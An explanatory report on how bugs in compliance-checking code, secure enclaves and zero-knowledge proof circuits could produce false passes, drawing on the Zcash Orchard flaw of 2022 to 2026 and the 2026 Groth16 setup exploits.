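# Bugs in the Code That Checks Treaty Compliance, in Secure Hardware and in Zero-Knowledge Proofs

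## How a compliance verdict is computed and where an error can enter

Compliance with some international agreements depends on facts that one side would rather not reveal. An agreement on AI, for example, might cap the computing power used to train any single model. Records of which chips a laboratory ran, for how long and on what would show whether it kept to the cap, but they would also reveal a good deal about how it builds its models. Its government will not hand these records to a rival, and the rival has no reason to accept an assurance of compliance without evidence. One proposed solution is to have a program read the records and release only a verdict of compliant or not compliant.

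*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a Verifier that wants to confirm the compliance of a Prover, which may be a private company or a government. Under its method, compute accounting, the Prover accounts for all of its large-scale AI computing, and every part of it must belong to a permitted activity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes AI systems that analyze sensitive data and output only a non-sensitive result, and estimates that these are one to four years away. Any such design needs code that turns private records into a verdict.

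The code that checks compliance is the *checking program*, and the exact statement of what it is supposed to decide is its *specification*. A sentence in a treaty is seldom exact enough to be a specification. For example, "No training run above 10^26 operations" leaves open whether a run that a laboratory stops and resumes a month later counts as one run or two, and whether a low-precision multiplication counts as much as a high-precision one. The negotiators have to settle those points before anyone can write the program, and the program then has to implement their decisions correctly.

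A checking program can make two kinds of error. It can report a breach where there was none, in which case the accused state will complain at once and has every motive to find the bug. It can also give a *false pass*, a verdict of compliant on data that break the rule. The state that benefits from a false pass keeps quiet about it, and the other state sees only the verdict it was hoping for.

The verdict might also come from a program other than the agreed one. The program runs on the inspected state's premises, and the state could replace it with one that always prints "compliant", which inspectors could not detect from the verdict alone. Two techniques address this. With an enclave, a chip signs a statement about which code ran. With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspected state supplies mathematical evidence that the code ran correctly.

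### An enclave and a signed report

An *enclave* is a part of a chip, or a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), that the hardware isolates from the owner of the computer it runs on. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by the industry's Confidential Computing Consortium, requires that outsiders, including the operating system and administrators, be unable to view or change the data in use, or to change the code. Intel's SGX isolates part of a single program, while AMD's SEV and Intel's newer TDX isolate whole virtual machines. All three keep data encrypted in main memory and decrypt it only inside the processor.

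In rough outline, a compliance check would start with the two states agreeing on the source code of the checking program and each compiling it. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same file bit for bit, both get the same file and so the same hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The open-source Project Oak relies on reproducible builds for this purpose in its guide to *Remote Attestation*. The inspected state then loads the file into an enclave on one of its own machines, and the chip hashes the loaded file. The program reads the training records and computes the verdict. Then the chip produces an *attestation*, a signed report of which code is running in the enclave.

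ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, lists the contents of an attestation report in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025): the hash of the code, the processor model, the firmware version, an identifier for the individual chip, and a signature that chains back to the processor vendor's public key. The report can also carry a little data from the program, which in a treaty check would be the verdict. The inspecting state verifies the signature, then compares the hash with the one it computed at home. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of this process, and it calls the expected hash a reference value. It also separates the party that appraises a report from the party that acts on the result, so a state could leave the appraisal to an international body but would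 then have to trust that body as well.

The *trusted computing base* is everything that must be correct for a security claim to hold. For enclaves, ANSSI divides it between the manufacturer and the user. The manufacturer provides the chip and its *firmware*, the low-level code that sets up and enforces the isolation, and the user provides the program inside the enclave. Attestation identifies both parts but doesn't test whether they are correct. ANSSI says the technology "will do nothing to protect against a misconfigured or vulnerable guest application".

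Treaty verification is a hard setting for secure hardware even without bugs, because the inspected state controls the building where the machine stands. ANSSI notes that chip vendors don't promise to resist physical attacks or attackers in the supply chain, including states, and it advises against relying on enclaves where the host may be hostile. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims only to make attacks economically or logically unviable, and concedes that nation states may weigh the costs differently. ANSSI's alternative is dedicated hardware in a controlled physical environment, which for two rival states would presumably mean some kind of joint custody.

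### A proof and a verifier

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The party that makes the proof is the *prover*, and the program that accepts or rejects it is the *verifier*. The treaty papers also use these words for the inspected state and the inspecting state, respectively. The inspecting state runs the verifier program on its own computers, so it doesn't need to trust the machine that produced the proof or the maker of that machine's chips.

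Proof systems work on polynomial equations over a *finite field*, not on ordinary programs. The field is usually the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with every sum and product replaced by its remainder on division by p. A *circuit* is the checking program rewritten as such equations, which engineers call *constraints*. Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026) point out in *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* that anything in the program that is not a polynomial, even a comparison of two numbers, has to be rewritten as equations with the same effect. The *witness* is the set of hidden values that the prover fills in to satisfy the constraints, including the training records and all the intermediate results of the calculation.

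Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of security flaws in such systems, set out the process as three algorithms:

- Setup produces a proving key pk and a *verifying key* vk, the fixed data, derived from one circuit, against which a verifier checks proofs.
- Prove(pk, x, w) takes the public values x and the witness w and returns a proof π.
- Verify(vk, x, π) returns 1 for accept or 0 for reject.

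In a treaty check, the public values would be the verdict, the limit and probably a hash of the training records. With the hash, the inspected state could not swap in different records between checks without detection.

A short proof can verify a long calculation because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. In many of these systems, the prover encodes the witness as polynomials and commits to them, which fixes them without revealing them. It must then reveal certain values at a point it could not predict, which is computed by hashing its earlier messages. When the field is much larger than d, a witness that breaks the constraints will almost certainly fail the check at a random point.

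*Soundness* means that the verifier does not accept false statements, except with negligible probability. *Completeness* means that it accepts true statements that a prover has honestly proved. In both definitions, the statement is "some witness satisfies these equations". The cryptography does not check whether the equations mean the same thing as the treaty.

Writing the equations by hand is slow and easy to get wrong. A *zkVM* is a proof system that avoids this by using a circuit that describes a whole processor, so it can prove runs of ordinary programs. The developer writes in a normal language such as Rust and compiles to the processor's instruction set, often the open standard RISC-V, and the circuit checks each instruction of the run. RISC Zero's *Receipts 101*, the guide to one such system, gives an example in which Alice and Bob agree on a program. Both hold its source code and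 its Image ID, a fingerprint of the compiled program. Alice runs the program and sends Bob a receipt containing the public output and the proof. Bob checks that the execution was valid and that the program matches the Image ID, which he should have computed himself or obtained through a channel he trusts. In the proof route to treaty verification, the inspected state takes Alice's role and its rival takes Bob's. The Image ID identifies the program, as the hash does for the enclave.

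### A counter that is too small

Here is how both routes can work perfectly and still deliver a false pass. The example is hypothetical.

The limit is 10^26 operations per training run. The programmers count in units of 10^18 operations and keep the total in a 32-bit number, which can hold any whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295. The limit is 100,000,000 of these units, so the counter can hold almost 43 times the limit, and a reviewer might well think that is enough.

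A laboratory then trains a model with 4.3×10^27 operations, 43 times the limit. That is 4,300,000,000 units, slightly more than the counter can hold. Fixed-width arithmetic drops whatever does not fit, much as a car's odometer rolls over after its last 9:

4,300,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = 5,032,704

The counter reads 5,032,704 units, or about 5.03×10^24 operations. This is a twentieth of the limit, and the program returns "compliant".

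The program doesn't crash when the counter overflows, because ordinary integer addition in Rust wraps around silently in an optimised build unless the developer turns overflow checks on. It also gives the right verdict on some runs that overflow the counter. A total of 4.4×10^27 operations would be recorded as 105,032,704 units, which is still over the limit, so the program would correctly report a breach. If totals beyond the counter's range fell at random, only about one in 43 would wrap to a value under the limit, so a tester who tried a handful of huge runs would probably see the right answer each time. A state that knew of the bug could choose the size of its run so that the total wrapped to a value under the limit.

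Suppose the two states ask for both kinds of evidence. In the enclave, the chip hashes the agreed code and signs a report that this code returned "compliant". In the zkVM, the prover shows that the agreed program, run on the hidden records, returned "compliant". Both claims are true and no one has tampered with anything, but the inspecting state has received the same wrong verdict twice. This is a *shared failure*, in which one fault makes two supposedly separate checks wrong at the same time.

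*SP1 and zkVMs*, Baird's checklist for auditors of zkVM programs, includes both 32-bit pitfalls and overflow protection, so auditors know to look for this kind of error. The error is easy to fix with a 64-bit counter, which would hold about 1.8×10^19 units, or 1.8×10^37 operations. The programmers could also keep the 32-bit counter and have the program halt on overflow. The inspecting state would then get no verdict and ask why, which is much better than getting a wrong verdict. According to the auditing firm zkSecurity, a zkVM's verifier confirms whether the run ended normally or in a panic, so an aborted run could not pass for a clean one. Either repair changes the program, and with it the hash and the Image ID, so both states have to approve the new version. Old verdicts stay in doubt until someone runs the corrected program on the old records, assuming the inspected state kept them.

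### An equation that is missing

On the proof route a circuit can also be wrong when the program behind it is right. A small piece of a checking program shows how. Let x be the number of violations in the records, and let out be 1 if there are none and 0 otherwise. A processor would simply compare x with 0. Equations cannot compare, so circuit writers use the fact that in a finite field every number except 0 has an inverse, a partner that gives 1 when the two are multiplied. With one extra witness value w, two constraints do the work:

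out = 1 − x·w

x·out = 0

*Basic Operators*, a page in the manual for the popular circuit language Circom, gives these two constraints, with different variable names, as its example of a test for zero.

In the field of 97 elements, every result is a remainder on division by 97. If the records contain 5 violations, then x = 5 and the honest prover sets w = 39, because 5 × 39 = 195 = 2 × 97 + 1, which leaves remainder 1. Then out = 1 − 1 = 0, which means violations exist, and x·out = 5 × 0 = 0, as required. With no violations, x·w is 0 for any w, so out = 1.

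If the constraint x·out = 0 is deleted, an honest prover still computes w = 39 and gets out = 0, but a dishonest one can set w = 0. Then out = 1 − 5 × 0 = 1, the remaining equation holds, and the verifier accepts a proof of no violations. In a full circuit, other constraints would tie x to the training records, but they would not prevent this, because x is correct and only w has been falsified. Restoring x·out = 0 blocks the false proof, since out = 1 would require 5 × 1 = 0, which is false in this field.

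A circuit is *underconstrained* if it has too few constraints and so accepts values that the intended computation would never produce. *Automated Detection of Under-Constrained Circuits in Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, by Pailoor, Chen and colleagues, gives a narrower formal test, in which a circuit C is underconstrained if some input i has two outputs o₁ ≠ o₂ such that C(i, o₁) and C(i, o₂) both hold. The damaged circuit meets this test at x = 5, where it accepts both out = 0 and out = 1. The intact circuit does not, because although w can take any value when x = 0, its value doesn't affect the output. Kolozyan and colleagues caution that having two outputs is only the most common form of the problem. For example, a circuit whose only constraint was out = 1 would give exactly one output for every x, but it would pass every state, whether or not it complied.

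Ordinary testing will not find the missing equation. With x·out = 0 deleted, the honest software still returns the right answer for all 97 possible values of x. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) notes that such bugs in zkVMs also do not appear as wrong register values, so its tool alters the witness near a chosen step of the run and checks whether all the constraints still hold. An overflow bug does show up in an honest run, but only if somebody tests a number that triggers it.

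Circuit languages make this mistake easy. Circom uses one symbol to compute a value and another to impose a constraint, and its zero test sets w with only the first. Chaliasos and colleagues list assigning a value without constraining it as a separate root cause of bugs. Pailoor and colleagues describe a real case in Circom's standard library, a decoder that should turn a number into a row of zeros with a single 1 at the matching position. Its constraints also accepted a row of all zeros. The repaired version uses the zero test.

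The privacy that makes zero-knowledge proofs attractive also makes it hard to investigate a flaw after it is found. An old proof does not reveal whether the prover used 39 or 0, and Chaliasos and colleagues note that in systems of this kind it can be very hard to tell whether anyone exploited a flaw. The Orchard circuit of the cryptocurrency Zcash contained a flaw that went unnoticed for years, which raised the worry that someone had counterfeited money. A similar flaw in a treaty's circuit would put every earlier pass in doubt. Fixing such a flaw by adding a constraint changes the circuit, which then needs a new verifying key, and a verifier that keeps the old key will go on accepting false proofs.

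Arithmetic in a finite field can also overflow, by wrapping around to 0. In the toy field, 97 violations leave remainder 0, so out = 1 and both equations still hold. Circom's default prime has 77 digits, so no count of violations will reach it. Wrapping still causes errors in real circuits, mostly where a developer breaks a number into bits and two different bit strings represent the same field element.

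### The layers, and which of them the two routes share

Chaliasos and colleagues divide a proof system into the circuit, the frontend compiler, the backend prover and verifier, and the surrounding application code. Enclaves have a comparable stack. The comparison below shows where an error can enter each.

| Layer | Enclave route | Proof route | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Agreed text of the rule | The same text | Yes |
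| Checking program | Source code, loaded into the enclave | The same source in a zkVM, or a hand-written circuit | Yes with a zkVM; otherwise only if both teams make the same mistake |
| Compiler | From source to the chip's instructions | From source to the zkVM's instructions, or from a circuit language to equations | In part |
| Machinery underneath | Chip and firmware | Circuit | No |
| Final check | Signature, code hash, firmware version | Verifier and verifying key | No |

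An error in the specification affects both routes, however well engineers implement it. If the agreed text counts a resumed run as a new run, a laboratory can split its training into pieces under the limit, and both routes will correctly report that each piece is small enough. *Formal verification*, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or circuit meets its specification, cannot fix a wrong specification. Kolozyan and colleagues observe that a proof of a misstated theorem passes the proof checker but establishes nothing.

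The Rust compiler handles a program the same way for an enclave and for a zkVM until it generates instructions for each processor, so a bug in the shared early stages would affect both. zkSecurity calls compiler bugs a non-negligible risk for zkVMs, even though the compilers are mature. Circuit languages have newer compilers, and *Lie to Me* (2026) found several whose constraints accept more witnesses than the source program allows. One of these bugs affected an elliptic curve operation and appeared only when a multiplier was zero. The effect is the same as in the example with 97 elements, but here the developer wrote the program correctly and the compiler omitted the constraint.

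Below the compiler, the two routes have little in common, so asking for both kinds of evidence does add protection. On the proof route, the danger is a gap in the circuit, and every program run on a zkVM depends on that zkVM's circuit. If the zkVM executes an instruction wrongly and its constraints allow the error, then, as zkSecurity puts it, "the proof system did its job faithfully", but it certified something other than what the program means under the RISC-V rules. On the enclave route, the danger is firmware that fails to keep the machine's owner out. A gap in a zkVM's multiplication circuit does not help an attacker break AMD's firmware, nor does a firmware flaw help anyone forge a proof.

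The final check, on the inspecting state's side, can also be wrong. A verifier may omit a step or hold the key to a different circuit. A valid signature on an attestation shows only that some genuine enclave produced the report, which is why ANSSI insists on comparing the code hash as well. Matching the hash may still not be enough, because it covers what the chip loaded at launch and the enclave can add memory pages afterwards. An appraiser who compares the hash but skips the firmware version will accept a report from a chip with an isolation flaw that the vendor has already announced and patched.

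## A missing constraint in Zcash, 2022 to 2026

Zcash, a cryptocurrency launched in 2016, lets its users hide who pays whom and how much. The computers that keep its public ledger, called nodes, can't see the details of a hidden payment, so they accept it only if it comes with a valid zero-knowledge proof that it obeys the rules. The payer is in much the same position as an inspected state, because she holds the private records and makes the proof, while everyone else sees only that it passed. If the nodes accepted a false proof, she could create money, so many strangers had a reason to look for a flaw. Yet from 31 May 2022 to the beginning of June 2026, the circuit behind Zcash's main hidden pool, Orchard, lacked a necessary constraint, and nobody reported it.

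### What the circuit had to guarantee

Money in Orchard is held as *notes*, each of which records an amount and its owner's address. The ledger stores only a commitment to each note, a short value that fixes the note's contents without revealing them. To spend a note without showing which one it is, the owner publishes a *nullifier*, a number she computes from the note and one of her secret keys. The nodes reject any payment whose nullifier has appeared before. This prevents double spending only if each note has exactly one nullifier.

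According to *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026), by the security firm BlockSec, the circuit's proof must show that the payer owns the note, that she derived the nullifier correctly and that the amounts balance. Checking that the amounts balance isn't enough to stop someone from creating money. If a note worth 10 coins had two nullifiers, its owner could spend it twice, and each payment would balance even though the second created 10 extra coins.

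Three equations tie a note to its nullifier. With the notation slightly simplified, they are:

ivk = Commit(ak, nk, rivk)

pk = [ivk] g

nf = Extract([F(nk, ρ) + ψ] G + cm)

The owner's viewing key, ivk, is a commitment to two other keys, ak and nk, with a random value rivk mixed in. Her address consists of pk and a short code that determines g. The nullifier nf depends on nk, the note's commitment cm, and two of the note's numbers, ρ and ψ. The letters g, pk and G stand for points on an elliptic curve. Adding two such points gives another point on the curve, and [k]P means k copies of P added together.

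A payer can therefore derive only one nullifier for a given note. The note fixes g and pk, and only one viewing key satisfies pk = [ivk] g. The commitment prevents her from finding a second nk that gives the same viewing key. The same equations protect the owner from theft, because ivk also depends on ak, the key that determines whose signature can release the note. Both protections depend on the circuit checking the middle equation.

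### The base point that nothing held in place

Circuits compute [k]P with a method called double-and-add. It is easiest to follow with ordinary whole numbers in place of curve points, so that [k]P is just k × P. Take k = 13, which is 1101 in binary, and a base of 5. The running total starts at 5 for the leading 1. For each later digit, the method doubles the total and, if the digit is 1, adds the base:

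5 → 2×5 + 5 = 15 → 2×15 = 30 → 2×30 + 5 = 65

The result is 13 × 5, as it should be. A circuit can't fetch the base from memory at each step the way a processor would. It has a table with a row for each step, and the prover writes the base into every row. Suppose the constraints check each doubling and each addition, and also check that all the rows contain the same base, but never check that this base is 5. A prover who writes 7 in every row gets

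5 → 2×5 + 7 = 17 → 2×17 = 34 → 2×34 + 7 = 75

Every step is correct and the rows are consistent with one another, but 75 is 8 × 5 + 5 × 7, not 13 × 5.

The Orchard circuit had this fault. Its real algorithm adds or subtracts the base at every step, but this doesn't affect the fault. According to the official security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), the circuit constrained the copies of the base inside the main loop to equal one another, but not to equal the actual base, which was g in the ownership check. The developers at the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), who led the repair, explain in *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* that the circuit could output [a] base + [b] B′, where B′ was a point the prover chose. This has the same form as the toy sum.

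The mistake was calling the wrong function. Orchard's circuit uses a proof system called halo2, which has two functions for putting an existing value in a new cell of the table. assign_advice() only writes the value, while copy_advice() also adds a constraint that the two cells match. The code used assign_advice() for both coordinates of the base. Programmers can make the same mistake with Circom's pair of symbols.

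The bug was next to an optimization that reviewers had good reason to examine. The usual formula for adding two curve points fails in a few special cases, and a formula that covers them all needs more constraints. To use fewer constraints, the loop applied the usual formula in its middle stage and the full one at the beginning and end. The advisory confirms that this was safe in principle, because reaching a special case would have required breaking the cryptography of the curve. The bug was in how the base was passed into the middle stage.

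Because the base was unconstrained, the circuit did not enforce pk = [ivk] g. A dishonest payer could have spent one note several times, using a different nullifier each time, and every proof would have passed verification. She could also have spent other people's notes, but only if she knew their private contents, which might have happened if someone had broken into the owner's wallet software.

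Honest wallet software copies g into the loop correctly, so normal use never revealed the bug, just as it would not have revealed the missing equation in the zero test. zkSecurity, which audited the corrected circuit in June 2026, explains that in general a value passed to a halo2 component only fills in the witness, and nothing binds it unless the component ties it to a constrained cell. Four years of normal traffic tested the circuit's completeness but barely tested its soundness.

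That audit also found similar problems in the same library. One component multiplies a fixed point by a secret number. A programmer who passes it the same number twice might assume that the circuit forces both multiplications to use that number, but it does not. Another component returns an unconstrained coordinate when it hashes an empty message. Orchard uses both components in ways that avoid these problems. zkSecurity left the library's SHA-256 circuit out of its review at the client's request, but notes that the circuit has serious soundness problems. Anyone who builds a new circuit from well-known components, as whoever writes a treaty's checking program probably would, inherits any gaps of this kind.

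### Discovery and a repair in two stages

Professional auditors reviewed the circuit several times after its launch without finding the bug, and BlockSec reports that audits with older AI models also missed it. Shortly before the discovery, a developer published machine-checked proofs about Orchard's cryptography. According to oxarbitrage's *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack*, the proofs reach up to the halo2 components.

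In April 2026 Shielded Labs, an independent organisation that supports Zcash, hired Taylor Hornby, a former security engineer at the Electric Coin Company, to look for flaws in the protocol. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and Hornby used it for a narrowly targeted review of the Orchard circuit. He found the flaw on 29 May. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that he and the model then wrote a complete exploit and ran it on a private test copy of the network, where it produced counterfeit coins without limit. BlockSec credits both Hornby and the model, since expert reviewers had missed the flaw for years and older models had missed it when run on their own.

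Hornby reported the flaw to ZODL just before midnight on 29 May, and ZODL's engineers confirmed it within hours. No single organisation controls Zcash, so repairing it required everyone who ran a node to adopt new rules, including exchanges and the miners whose machines add new blocks to the ledger.

They did it in two stages. First, an emergency rule switched Orchard off by rejecting every payment that involved the pool. This was a soft fork, which tightens the rules without requiring a new kind of transaction. ZODL chose it partly because fixing the circuit directly would have shown anyone who read the new code where the flaw was. ZODL began talking privately to miners and exchanges on the evening of 31 May and aimed to activate the halt at 10 p.m. Eastern time on 1 June. The first attempt failed, and a second patch took effect about two hours late. The network was unsteady for a few hours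 while miners switched to it.

The second stage introduced the corrected circuit. It required a hard fork, a change that old software rejects, because every node had to adopt the new verifying key. The upgrade, NU6.2, took effect at 00:05 Eastern time on 3 June and switched Orchard back on after about a day.

Published dates for the fix range from 1 to 3 June, partly because writers mean different stages and partly because of time zones. The halt came late on 1 June in Denver, which was 2 June in universal time. The corrected circuit came late on 2 June in Denver, which was 3 June in universal time. Wilcox and his co-authors date the emergency fix to 1 June and the end of the response to 2 June, while The Defiant, a news site, dates the same two events to 2 and 3 June.

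The developers made a small code change, replacing assign_advice() with copy_advice() in the loop's first row, so that the first copy of the base must equal the real one. The old constraint that all copies agree then ensures that the rest are correct too. Nodes now hold two verifying keys, which the software labels as insecure and fixed, and choose between them according to the proof's circuit. Presumably they keep the insecure key so that they can still process the old part of the ledger. Its proofs remain valid under the old rules, even if the statements they are supposed to prove are false.

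Two rival states would find it hard to copy the quiet halt. ZODL could ask miners to trust it for a day and explain later. If a state asked its rival to suspend all checks at once without saying why, the rival would probably refuse, and it would have to consider whether the request was a pretext.

### Whether anyone used the flaw

The developers found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but exploitation would have left none. The false values in a double-spend are private inputs, which the proof hides, and the nullifiers it produces look like any others, random numbers that have not appeared before. The advisory mentions one statistical approach, which is to look for users who split money into many notes and later gather it up again, but the results would be inconclusive because ordinary users who want privacy behave in similar ways. Theft would be easier to detect, since the rightful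 owner would eventually find her note unspendable, but she might not be able to tell whether someone had used the flaw or stolen her key.

The two organisations closest to the repair described the danger differently. The Defiant reports that the Zcash Foundation said the flaw could have allowed double-spending inside Orchard but could not have inflated the total supply. Wilcox and colleagues wrote that someone exploiting the flaw could have created unlimited counterfeit coins inside Orchard. Both descriptions are accurate. Zcash publicly counts the value that enters and leaves each pool, so nobody could have taken more out of Orchard than others had put in, but there was no such limit inside the pool. In *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that "there's no way of knowing if anyone exploited the vulnerability".

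Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw, because few people had both the ability and the opportunity to do so before it was fixed. They note that it had escaped many of the world's best cryptographers for years, and that Hornby, who found it, was unusually skilled, was deliberately looking for this kind of flaw and had the newest tools. The developers fixed it within days of his discovery.

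The years of failed scrutiny show that the flaw was hard to find, but the cryptographers who missed it are the ones who would have reported it. An attacker who found it in 2023 would have kept quiet, and the public record would look the same. Hornby's skill and tools matter mostly for the last few days of May 2026, when an attacker with the same model might also have been looking for the flaw. Earlier AI audits missed it, which suggests that an attacker relying on older models would probably have missed it too. But those audits are no evidence about a patient human expert, who needed no AI to notice the wrong function in two lines of published code. The fast repair limited the danger only after 29 May.

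So the argument makes exploitation improbable without coming close to excluding it. The people making it also have a stake in the answer, since one of them, Zooko Wilcox, co-founded Zcash, but they say outright that users should not rely on their assessment. Investors did not rely on it, and the currency's price fell even though nobody had shown that any coin was counterfeit. The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%* (2026) records the fall within a day of the disclosure on 4 June, and BlockSec puts the eventual drop at more than 40 percent.

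Repairing a treaty's circuit would leave its earlier verdicts in doubt, as it did with Zcash, but the inspecting state could have them rechecked. Zcash cannot ask four years of anonymous payers to prove their payments again under the corrected circuit. A treaty has one known prover, and the agreement could require it to keep the records behind every hash it publishes. After a repair, the inspected state would run the new circuit on the old records, and a run that had passed falsely would now fail. A claim to have lost the records would also be informative. The agreement has to include the obligation to keep records from the start, because a state that has cheated will not volunteer to keep the evidence.

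### Closing the pool and counting what leaves

Zcash's developers could not see the amounts moving within Orchard, so they relied on the amounts entering and leaving the pool, which are public. Nodes use these to keep a running balance and refuse any withdrawal that would take it below zero. Zcash calls this rule the turnstile, and it was in place long before Hornby found the flaw.

The turnstile was weak at detecting forgery while Orchard stayed open. Suppose honest users have put 100 coins into a pool and someone has forged 20 more, so that together they appear to own 120. If they withdraw 30 and others deposit 40, the public balance is 110, and nothing looks wrong. BlockSec points out that a forger could withdraw counterfeit coins in small amounts for years without triggering the turnstile. The emergency check that found the supply intact therefore shows only that total withdrawals from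 the pool had not exceeded total deposits.

The remedy was an upgrade named NU6.3, which on 28 July 2026 closed the Orchard pool to incoming value, while still letting value leave. It also opened a new pool, Ironwood, with the corrected circuit and its own separate lists of notes and nullifiers. Galaxy Research, the research arm of a digital-asset company, put the amount then in Orchard at about 3.66 million ZEC (Zcash's coin), worth roughly $1.7 billion. Wilcox gave the total supply as 16 million, in remarks that MetaTrader's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One* reproduces, so a little under a quarter of all ZEC was in a pool whose contents nobody could verify. Two days after the upgrade, just over 410,000 ZEC had reached Ironwood.

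In the closed version of the example, the public balance stands at 100, and no new deposits arrive to hide a shortage. Only the first 100 of the 120 coins can leave. The turnstile guarantees that the supply outside Orchard is correct, but it only counts coins and does not distinguish counterfeits from real ones. If the forger leaves early, her 20 coins pass through and honest holders who leave later bear the loss. Galaxy's description of any counterfeits as "permanently quarantined" is therefore too generous, though Galaxy also acknowledges that a shortfall would fall on whoever leaves last.

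We may never know whether anyone used the flaw. In June, Wilcox and colleagues hoped that an upgrade would prove that no counterfeit coins existed in Orchard. By the launch, Wilcox claimed only that anyone who ran a node could confirm the total supply from the first day. Galaxy reasons that if Orchard empties without a shortfall, the flaw was never used. But in *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?*, ZODL's developers expect that Orchard will never empty, because some owners have lost their keys. Lost coins would also hide forged ones. If honest users can never withdraw 20 of their 100 coins, a forger can withdraw 20 false ones and the honest users can still withdraw the other 80. A refused withdrawal would be strong evidence of counterfeiting, but if none is ever refused, a small doubt will remain.

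Even so, this is a good remedy, and it would have been worth having even if no one had ever found the flaw. The turnstile does not depend on the circuit. It only adds and subtracts public figures, so a bug in a complicated proof can do only limited damage outside the pool.

An AI agreement might want a similar check based on counting chips instead of coins. Inspectors would need to know how many chips a site held and how fast each could run. They could then calculate the most computing the site could have done in a month and compare it with the total in its declared training runs. In the earlier example of the overflowing counter, this would show that the site had the capacity for hundreds of times more work than the program had recorded. That would not prove a breach, since idle chips leave the same gap as hidden runs. The count would also be far rougher than Zcash's, which is exact to the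 smallest fraction of a coin. But it would give the inspecting state a reason to ask further questions despite the valid proof.

### The flaw of 2018

In 2018 Zcash's developers found a different flaw, in an earlier proof system, that could have let someone forge coins. They repaired it in secret before disclosing it on 5 February 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that the team told few people and used encrypted messages, for fear that an insider or a spy would exploit the flaw before it was fixed. Other cryptocurrencies used the same technology. The team warned a couple of the largest, but some smaller projects still appeared to be vulnerable on the day of the announcement.

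Unlike Orchard's missing constraint, the earlier flaw was outside the circuit, in the proof system's setup. The setup published a set of fixed values for provers and verifiers to use, including some that it should have withheld. A dishonest prover could have used these extra values to make proofs of false statements. A reviewer could have checked every equation in the circuit, found them all correct and complete, and still have missed the flaw.

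## Verifiers that accepted false proofs: setup errors and unbound values in 2025 and 2026

The 2018 flaw came from a setup that published too much. In February 2026, attackers drained two small cryptocurrency projects whose setups had never been finished, so that each project's verifier would accept a proof of any statement. The circuits again played no part. In a treaty, the inspecting state runs the verifier for its own protection, and the inspected state has a motive to exploit such a bug.

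### A setup step that nobody ran

Veil Cash was a pool in which users deposited coins and later withdrew them to another address, with a zero-knowledge proof that they had made one of the deposits. FoomCash, a lottery, used the same kind of proof for its payouts. Both relied on Groth16, a widely used proof system with very short proofs. A Groth16 proof consists of three points on elliptic curves, A, B and C, and the verifier checks a single equation:

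e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(X, γ) · e(C, δ)

The points α, β, γ and δ (alpha, beta, gamma and delta) belong to the verifying key. The verifier computes X itself from the public values, which in a treaty check would include the verdict. The function e is a *pairing*. Every point is some number of copies of a standard point, and the pairing of two points depends only on the product of their two numbers. If small letters stand for those numbers, the equation amounts to

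a·b = α·β + x·γ + c·δ

Nobody is supposed to know the numbers in the key, and the verifier can check the equation without them.

The term x·γ ties the proof to the public statement, and c·δ carries evidence that depends on the witness. Gamma and delta have to be unrelated secret numbers. A prover who wants to pass off one statement as another changes x, and as long as γ and δ are unrelated, it can't find a change in c that makes up the difference. If they are equal, the equation becomes

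a·b = α·β + (x + c)·γ

and only the sum of x and c matters. Suppose x is 7 for "not compliant" and 11 for "compliant", and a state has an honest proof of "not compliant" with c = 12. The sum is 19. With c = 8 the same proof supports "compliant", because 11 + 8 is also 19. Real provers work with points and not with the numbers behind them, but the adjustment needs only public information. A forger doesn't even need an honest proof to start from.

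zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* traces the equal values to the software that both teams used, snarkjs. A Groth16 setup has two phases. The first produces parameters that any circuit can reuse. The second is specific to one circuit, and in it each participant multiplies δ by a random secret and then destroys the secret. Snarkjs begins the second phase with γ and δ both at the same standard point, as a placeholder, and leaves it to the user to run the command that randomises δ. Neither team ran it. An unfinished key still accepts honest proofs, so ordinary withdrawals worked and gave no hint of trouble.

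Around 20 February someone took 2.9 ETH, worth about $5,000, from Veil Cash in a single transaction. The security firm Decurity moved another 2.025 ETH from the remaining pools to safety, and whoever took the 2.9 ETH later returned it. Veil Cash recovered everything, according to *Default Settings*, an article on Rekt, a site whose anonymous authors cover cryptocurrency thefts. By then analysts had published a full explanation with working code.

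FoomCash had the same two equal values in its verifying key. On 26 February two separate actors emptied its contracts on two blockchains, and Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* puts the total at $2.26 million. Decurity, which said it acted to forestall thieves, took the larger part and returned $1.84 million, about 81 percent of the total. FoomCash paid it a fee of $100,000. A researcher known as duha kept the other $320,000 or so, since FoomCash had publicly offered those tokens to anyone whose code could take them. FoomCash's social media accounts had been silent since November, and nobody there seems to have read about Veil Cash in time to replace the verifying key, which would have prevented the loss.

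Anyone can find this fault by checking whether two entries in a public key, γ and δ, are equal. Veil Cash had hired auditors, but their assignment did not include the verifier. zkSecurity admits that its own audits often leave out deployment, which it now intends to insist on reviewing. After the thefts, the security firm Dedaub searched many blockchains for other keys with γ equal to δ and found none that protected significant sums.

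The key from the setup is safe as long as at least one participant destroys its secret, so if two rival states both contribute, each needs to trust only itself. But they would have to repeat the second phase of the setup every time they changed the circuit, even to fix a bug, and each would have to confirm that its own contribution had gone into the final key.

### Questions drawn from a hash

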